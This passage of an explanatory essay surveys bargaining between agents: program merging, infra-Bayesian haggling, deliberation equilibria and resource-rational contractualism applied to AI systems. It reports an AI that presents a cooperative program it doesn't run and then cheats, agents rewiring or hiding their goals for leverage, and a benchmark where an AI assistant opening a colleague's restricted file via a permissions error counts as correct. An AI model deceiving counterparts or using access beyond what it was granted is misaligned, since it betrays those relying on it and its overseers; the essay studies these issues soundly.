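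When Ada and Ben swap harvests, each can guarantee themselves 2 crates by cheating. The machine could therefore enforce 6 crates each, or an average of 7⅓ for Ada and 2 for Ben, or anything in between. Programs that read each other's code can reach the same set of outcomes. Neither method determines which outcome Ada and Ben should choose. Dai said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

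Watching the construction matters because an AI system can show someone a program it doesn't actually run. *Proof of Collusion* describes a system that writes a cooperative program, presents it as its own code, and then cheats. Suggested safeguards include tamper-resistant hardware, audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs. These are costly, and each one requires trusting something else, such as the auditors.

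Ngo made two objections to Dai's proposal. The first is that it works only if each party's code contains an explicit utility function that the builders can combine with the others. If the parties are neural networks that nobody can interpret, the builders don't know what to write in the new program.

His second objection is that the proposal rewards parties for changing their own goals. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing a cake, get nothing without a deal, and have agreed to use the Nash solution. With their original utility functions, each gets half. Before the merger, Ada rewires herself so that walking away is worth as much to her as 60% of the cake. The Nash solution now maximises (a − 0.6)(1 − a), where a is her share, so she gets 80%. This is a large gain by her original standards, and she has not lied, since an inspection would confirm that her new goals are real. If Ben has done the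 same, no division satisfies them both, so the proposal recreates the commitment race in a different form.

A commenter suggested basing the merger on each party's real utility function, which investigators might recover from records of how each AI system was trained. A superintelligent system could probably guess the other's goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because equally intelligent agents may be as good at hiding their goals as at detecting them. Another reply was that AI systems might deliberately develop a way to open themselves to inspection if the other side does the same. The commenter compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union tolerating some of each other's spies, who could report that a supposed attack was a false alarm.

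If merging is easier for agents with explicit utility functions, other agents may feel pressure to simplify their goals before they understand them. Ngo took this worry seriously, since companies can merge partly because "maximise shareholder value" is a simple goal, and royal marriages could unite countries because the rulers' interests stood in for their subjects'. He concluded that what matters most is whether others can read an agent's goals, not whether it maximises expected utility. He also hoped that powerful agents would keep using some of their resources to serve the values of their weaker predecessors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. This hope needs more support, because a predecessor that has already handed over its resources can't punish successors that ignore its values.

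### Haggling without a shared plan

Markets, auctions and votes all require the parties to adopt common rules. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* considers agents that have no such agreement and play the same game repeatedly. Each agent knows its own rewards and sees what the others do, but may not know what they want. The agents can have different priors, and they never exchange programs.

An ordinary Bayesian learner can learn to predict Ben only if its prior gives some probability to the way he behaves. If Ada is such a learner and Ben is as complex as she is, she can't represent every agent he might be, so her prior may leave out the agent he is. This is known as the *grain-of-truth problem*. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and others, avoids it by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of what the other side does. The agent treats the rest as unknown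 and judges each plan by its worst case.

The agents still need a manageable list of hypotheses. "Ben always trades honestly" is too simple, since it ignores that he may react to Ada. But a list of every possible reaction would be far too long. If Ada and Ben each have two actions per round, there are 1,024 possible histories after five rounds, so the number of deterministic rules for Ben's sixth move alone has 309 digits.

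*Infra-Bayesian haggling* uses *regular decision processes*, which have a limited number of internal states. The current state and the action determine how likely each observation is, and together with the observation they determine the next state. Tit-for-tat, which trades honestly at first and then copies the other side's last move, needs only two states, one for each move it might copy next. In the simplified version the essay analyses, a hypothesis lists the possible observations without giving their probabilities, so a single observation that isn't on the list refutes it. The set of hypotheses always includes a "wildcard" that allows any observation and so can't be refuted.

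Even this restriction leaves many hypotheses. If each agent has two actions, there are 20,736 ways to specify a two-state process and over five billion billion to specify a five-state one, although many are equivalent. Each agent therefore keeps only a finite set of fairly simple hypotheses.

An agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience has refuted.
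2. From the rest, it selects those that promise the highest utility, assuming that it plays its best strategy and that anything the hypothesis leaves open goes as badly as possible.
3. It picks one of these at random, according to its prior.
4. It plays the best strategy for that hypothesis until something refutes it.

This makes the agent an optimist that gradually lowers its demands. When Ada and Ben swap harvests, each starts with the hypothesis that the other will always trade honestly, in which case cheating would yield 8 crates. Both cheat, so both hypotheses fail at once. Each then tries slightly less ambitious hypotheses, such as that the other will tolerate being cheated most of the time. These fail too, and the demands keep falling until both can be met together.

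If both demand 6 crates, they still have to start trading honestly at the same time. *Password hypotheses* make this possible. One of Ada's might be that if she plays "cheat, trade, trade, cheat", Ben will trade honestly from then on as long as she does. Ben has similar hypotheses about Ada. Most attempts fail because one of them finishes their password before the other, but there are many passwords of different lengths, so they can happen to finish together. If they do, both get 6 crates a round and neither sees anything that refutes their hypothesis, so they carry on trading.

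### What the haggling guarantees

The essay proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's average reward in the limit, as its patience increases without bound, is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. A second result extends this to every hypothesis of the simplified type by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient. Both results assume that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state. Someone who refuses to trade again after being cheated once violates this assumption, because Ada can't test a demand on such a person without ruining her chances.

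These guarantees apply to a single learner. The wildcard is always true, so Ada can count on at least 2 crates a round in the long run, but she would get 2 by farming alone. Nobody has proved that two hagglers reach the Pareto frontier. The essay conjectures that two players will settle either close to it or on an outcome in which one plays the strategy that guarantees its security level and the other plays its best response. In the harvest swap, that strategy and the best response to it are both to cheat, so the second outcome would give each player 2 crates.

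The split also depends on the priors. If Ada has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Ben, she runs out of them sooner, lowers her demands first and ends up with less. If she has far fewer, she may fall to the wildcard before he has lowered his demands to a reasonable level. An agent's designers would therefore want to give it plenty of ambitious hypotheses, but if everyone does this, the haggling takes longer.

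If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the first 60 rounds make up about 95% of the game's total value, so agents that take that long to find the right passwords have lost most of what they could have gained. The method replaces a hard calculation with a long series of failed attempts, and therefore suits only very patient agents.

With three or more players, haggling can fail even if everyone is patient. In one of the essay's examples, each of three players names a partner, and any two who name each other share a prize. The first two to match keep naming each other indefinitely, and the third is shut out. In another, Alice and Bob stop as soon as their own demands are met, and the result isn't Pareto-optimal.

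Kosoy, who came up with the idea and guided the essay, later reviewed it and acknowledged that she wasn't impartial. She considers it a potentially important step, but says the argument that learners would reach these outcomes is informal and not yet a rigorous conjecture. She also doesn't know whether games with more than two players always have an efficient outcome of this kind.

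## Bargaining when thinking is costly

Haggling takes rounds of play, and planning takes computer time. In most of the models so far, someone outside the bargain decides how much of each to use. In Demski's policy selection, for instance, a designer must choose how long the short run lasts. Another approach lets each party choose its own computation, so a theory of bargaining must also cover what each party thinks about and when it stops thinking.

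### Two dispatchers and a deadline

Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, consider two delivery companies, each with its own vans and addresses. Finding the cheapest routes is NP-hard for each company. They might save mileage by pooling their vans and addresses, but planning the joint routes is just as hard and leaves less time to plan their own.

Suppose Ada and Ben run the two companies, and each has a computer that can take T steps before a deadline. At every step, each decides whether to work on their own round, the other's or the joint one. Their algorithms always have a usable plan ready and improve it as they run. At the deadline, one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to use the proposer's joint plan and pay the other a stated sum. If the other refuses, each uses their best plan for their own round. The value of that plan is their *fallback*.

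In a *deliberation equilibrium*, neither agent can gain by changing what it computes, offers or accepts, at any point in the game. Each agent acts on its beliefs about what the other has computed, and those beliefs have to fit the strategies both are following. (The 2000 paper uses the standard term "perfect Bayesian equilibrium", and Larson and Sandholm introduced the new name later.)

The model assumes that computing is free until the deadline and impossible afterwards, that the agents don't communicate before then, and that the value of one company's own plan doesn't depend on the other's. Both agents also know how quickly the algorithm tends to improve each plan. They store this as a tree, built from past runs, that gives the probability of each improvement after any series of earlier ones.

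If both know that Ada will make the offer, Ben should work only on his own round and accept anything that at least matches his fallback. He gains nothing by working on the joint round, because they would use Ada's plan and she will offer him no more than she must.

Ada's best strategy is also simple if she can predict exactly how the plans will improve. Suppose a computer that worked on only one plan until the deadline could find a joint plan worth £600, a plan for Ada's round worth £300, or a plan for Ben's worth £200. She spends all her time on the joint plan, offers Ben £200 and keeps £400. If the joint plan would be worth only £450, she would keep £250 after paying him, which is less than £300, so she works on her own round instead and they don't pool. She never gains by dividing her time, and she never works on Ben's round, because she already knows what his fallback will be.

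When Ada can't predict this, she may gain by working on Ben's round. Suppose her own round is worth nothing to her however much she computes, and the joint plan will be worth £600 if she gives it all her time. Ben's fallback will be either £100 or £300, with equal probability. If she offers £300, he always accepts and she keeps £300. If she offers £100, he accepts half the time and she averages £250. Now suppose one step on Ben's round would tell her which fallback he will have, but would reduce the value of the joint plan to £580. She could then offer exactly his fallback and would average £380.

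That step helps Ada but leaves the pair worse off overall. Ben's average falls from £300 to £200, and their total falls from £600 to £580, because she has used computer time to find out how little she can pay him. A merged agent would have no reason to take this step, or to use Ben's computer time on a round that nobody will drive.

| Who will propose | Deadline | How plans improve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
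| Known | Known | Predictably | The proposer works only on the joint plan or only on its own |
| Known | Unknown | Predictably | An algorithm finds the proposer's best strategy in time proportional to T² |
| Known | Known or unknown | Unpredictably | An algorithm finds it, but the bound on its running time grows at least exponentially with T |
| Unknown | Known or unknown | Either | A general method finds some equilibrium, possibly more slowly |

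In the last case, each agent wants a good fallback in case it receives the offer and a good joint plan in case it makes one. Larson and Sandholm claim that some of these games have no equilibrium unless the agents randomise what they compute. Their two-step example doesn't establish this, because its defining inequalities, as printed, can all hold only if they are equalities, and then both agents are indifferent and don't need to randomise.

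The model covers only two agents, who can't make offers while still computing. Ada's T steps also don't include the time she needs to work out her strategy.

### Shortcuts to an agreement

People often have to decide whether something is worth negotiating over, and they rarely calculate the answer. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose a psychological theory of how people decide. *Contractualism* is a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to. In this version, the ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate over the particular case, and the main illustration is the Nash solution. *Resource-rational* means making the best use of limited time, information and mental effort. According to the theory, people approximate the ideal with shortcuts that sacrifice some accuracy to save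 effort.

They can save effort by avoiding a meeting, either by imagining how it would go or by reusing the results of past ones. They can also save effort by settling something more general than the case in front of them, such as how much each person's interests count, or a rule about what to do. Combining these options gives nine methods, and the one at the bottom right takes the least effort.

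| What the agreement covers | Actually negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Talk it through | Ask what the others would say | Follow a precedent |
| How much each person's interests count | Bargain over the weights, often by showing anger or gratitude | Ask whether the others would feel undervalued | Apply the usual weights |
| A rule | Debate and adopt one | Ask "what if everybody did that?" | Follow the existing rule |

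Harsanyi's weighted sum is one of the shortcuts in this scheme. The parties bargain once over the weights, and then only have to forecast how each decision would affect each person. Following rules takes even less thought because it doesn't require a forecast, but the rules have to be general enough to be worth remembering and specific enough not to go wrong too often.

Levine and colleagues predict that people will put in more effort when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect they would personally gain from a new negotiation. People should also be able to work out what a rule is for and use that to decide when to make exceptions. In a coffee shop, for example, someone who was given the wrong drink can go back to the front of the queue, but someone in a hurry can't. The queue is meant to share out the waiting fairly, and the customer with the wrong drink has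 already waited.

Imagining a negotiation over a particular case is called *virtual bargaining*. Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and others developed the idea to explain how people coordinate without talking. Each person asks what they would all agree to if they could discuss it, then does their part of that agreement. The outcome may not be an equilibrium. In Ada and Ben's contest over 7 crates, for example, both yielding is not an equilibrium, but two growers in the same position would probably agree to it, so virtual bargainers might both yield. The method can also pick one equilibrium when a game has several.

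The same reasoning applies to permission. You might take a granola bar from a colleague's desk because you are sure she would say yes. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably consent.

### What the experiments show

In one experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, participants judged whether it was acceptable for someone to earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue when the neighbour couldn't be reached. A model of virtual bargaining, in which painting the house is acceptable if the neighbour receives enough of the money that they would have agreed, predicted these judgments better than models based on rules or on total welfare. Total welfare wouldn't explain why it matters who gets the money.

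Five preregistered online experiments, with 3,636 participants in total, tested contractualism more broadly. They included a new game, played for real rewards, in which contractualism, rule-following and concern for consequences lead to different choices. Considerations such as consent and mutual interest heavily influenced participants' choices in the game and also affected their moral judgments in three other settings.

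*Resource rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction about stakes by varying them in two moral dilemmas. As the stakes rose, people relied less on a general rule and more on a method that took more effort. The study also found mixed evidence that language models did the same.

These results support the claim that people think about consent and put in more effort when more is at stake. They don't show that people put in the right amount of effort. Testing that would require measuring how much time and effort the extra thinking takes and how much it improves the decision. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), one of 27 published commentaries on the theory, argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. Commentators also noted that people often keep to a rule in life-and-death dilemmas,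 despite the high stakes. One explanation is that following a rule makes them look trustworthy, a benefit unrelated to saving effort.

It is also hard to tell which ideal a shortcut approximates. The rule "don't steal" could be a shortcut for bargaining or for maximising everyone's total welfare. *What is Morality for?* (Lieder, Cheung and Maier) compares contractualism with two rival accounts of what morality is for, and a rival ideal can be combined with resource-rationality in the same way. Experiments can distinguish the ideals only where they disagree. For example, if two people divide ten tokens, worth $1 each to the first person and $2 each to the second, maximising the total gives every token to the second person, while the Nash solution gives each person five.

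### A version for AI systems

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should use the same kind of scheme when their decisions affect people with conflicting interests. They suggest choosing the method m that maximises

E[(the product of the parties' gains from method m) − (the cost of m)].

The product is the one the Nash solution maximises. The cost covers computation, storage and asking people what they want. A slow method is worth using if the information it provides raises the expected product by more than the extra cost.

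The formula is flawed because subtracting a cost makes its answer depend on the units of utility. Suppose a stored rule would give Ada 5 units of the greenhouse and Ben 7.5, for a product of 37.5. A full bargain would find the Nash solution, with a product of about 38.5, but would cost 2 more than the rule, so the rule scores higher. If Ada multiplies her utility function by ten, the products become 375 and about 385, and the bargain scores higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash solution itself doesn't have this problem. One remedy would be to subtract each party's share of the cost from that party's gain before multiplying, with the cost measured in the same units as the gain.

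Levine and colleagues tested a simpler version of the proposal on the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They first developed their prompts on stories similar to those in Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*. In these stories, a stranger offers Hank money to interfere with an absent neighbour's property, for example $1 million to replace one flower with a plastic one, or 10 cents to pour concrete down the drains.

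The main test used 240 cases about AI agents. In half of them, which the researchers called hard, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In one hard case, an AI assistant can open a colleague's restricted file because of a permissions error. The file contains a figure needed for a $1 million grant proposal, and the colleague is unreachable. In the easy version, the file holds confidential genetic data and opening it would save about 15 minutes.

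| Instruction to the model | Accuracy | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Reasonably high, but lower on hard cases | Very short |
| Apply the obvious rules | Nearly perfect on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | High on easy cases, with negotiation used more often on hard ones | In between |

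The benefit of letting the model choose was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

This shows that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on some cases than on others. But it is weak evidence that simulated bargaining finds the right answer, because the researchers set the correct answers by asking what would be mutually beneficial, which is also what they told the model to look for in the negotiation prompt. Breaking the rule was also correct in every hard case and wrong in every easy one. The researchers say future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs and cases more representative of what AI agents face.

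### Deciding how much to think

An agent that chooses between methods has to estimate how well each would do before using it. If it makes that estimate carefully, it has to decide how much care to take, then how carefully to make that decision, and so on. Larson and Sandholm avoid this regress by not counting the computation agents use to work out their strategies. The 2025 test avoided it with a fixed instruction to simulate a negotiation only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

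Applying a fixed instruction is much easier than working out the bargain it replaces, and so is comparing nine methods when the agent knows how much thinking each usually takes and how good its results usually are. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could learn to make this choice by trial and error, with rewards for both being accurate and using less computation. This should work for familiar cases. It is less reliable for unfamiliar ones, where the choice matters most, because the agent may not notice what makes a case unusual until it has thought about it for some time.

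The parties may also disagree about how much thinking to do. Levine and colleagues give the example of two coworkers who both want a vacant office. If the existing rule favours seniority, the junior coworker may call for a fresh negotiation and the senior one may say it isn't worth the trouble. They then have to bargain over which method to use. The designers of a merged agent need to settle this in advance, and a designer who knows which party the stored rules favour has a reason to set the threshold for renegotiation high or low.

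### Whether others can exploit a shortcut

Larson and Sandholm warn that simplifications that do little harm to an agent acting alone can be catastrophic in a game. Even a nearly optimal strategy may give other agents a reason to behave differently, and the result can be far from what the designer wanted.

Thresholds are easy to exploit. If Ada reconsiders a rule only when at least £100 is at stake, Ben can make ten demands of £60 instead of one of £600. Virtual bargaining has a similar weakness. If Ben knows that Ada will yield because they would have agreed to that, he can insist on 7 crates and get them. An AI system that breaks rules whenever everyone would benefit relies on someone's description of the benefits, so a person who wants it to open a restricted file can exaggerate them.

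Simple rules are sometimes safer for this reason. Ben can't talk Ada out of a rule she applies without thinking, and others can easily check whether she is following it. But he can still look for cases the rule handles badly. Ada could defend herself by thinking harder whenever she suspects manipulation, although Ben could then waste her time by acting suspiciously.

The psychological theory assumes that the parties can walk away freely and that their agreements are binding. Levine and colleagues leave coercion and unenforceable agreements for future work, so the theory doesn't yet cover threats or commitment races.

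### Absent parties and disputed facts

Virtual bargaining seems to suit Ngo's paperclip and staple makers because it doesn't require communication, but each party must imagine roughly the same negotiation. People can often do this because they know a lot about what other people want. Agents in separate universes would have to infer one another's values and bargaining positions from a prior, as in Treutlein's model, so virtual bargaining may be no easier for them than the original problem.

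Some parties couldn't negotiate even if they were present. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining more ordinary moral judgments than its proponents acknowledge, including judgments about animals and future generations. Levine and colleagues accept a related limit for infants, who have almost no bargaining power, and attribute parents' sense of duty to evolution rather than agreement. For a merged agent, someone must therefore decide who counts as a party before any bargain, real or imagined, can begin.

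When the parties disagree about facts, they can agree on what to assume. An insurer and a farmer might settle a claim by assuming that a flood destroyed all the crops, even if the insurer doubts it. Levine and colleagues note that people can't simply agree to *believe* something, and call for more research on how people negotiate what to assume.

With a shared assumption, the agent doesn't have to track how well each party predicts, but it can no longer use the bets in Critch's theorem. If Alice and Bob agree to treat a red cake and a green cake as equally likely, and give their interests equal weight, the manager splits the cake. Each then expects 20 instead of 27, about a quarter less, but neither can end up with nothing.

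### Good on average or good in every case

An approximation factor, such as the 1.45 for dividing indivisible goods, holds even in the worst case. A resource-rational method only has to give the best expected result, after costs, among the methods the agent can use. If all of those methods are poor, the best may still be far from the ideal. In a deliberation equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Ada's step on Ben's round, for example, was part of her best strategy even though it reduced their total.

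Suppose Ada can choose between two shortcuts that require the same amount of thinking. The first achieves 95% of the greatest possible gain in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other, so it averages about 94%. The second averages 80% and never achieves less than half. The first is the resource-rational choice because its average is higher, but only the second has a guaranteed factor.

If the cases arise by chance, the first shortcut is probably better. A guarantee also doesn't mean that a method will finish before the deadline, since a polynomial-time method can still be too slow. But if Ben can influence which cases arise, he may be able to make the one bad case in a hundred come up every time. Ada's average under the first shortcut would then fall to zero, while the second would still give her at least half.
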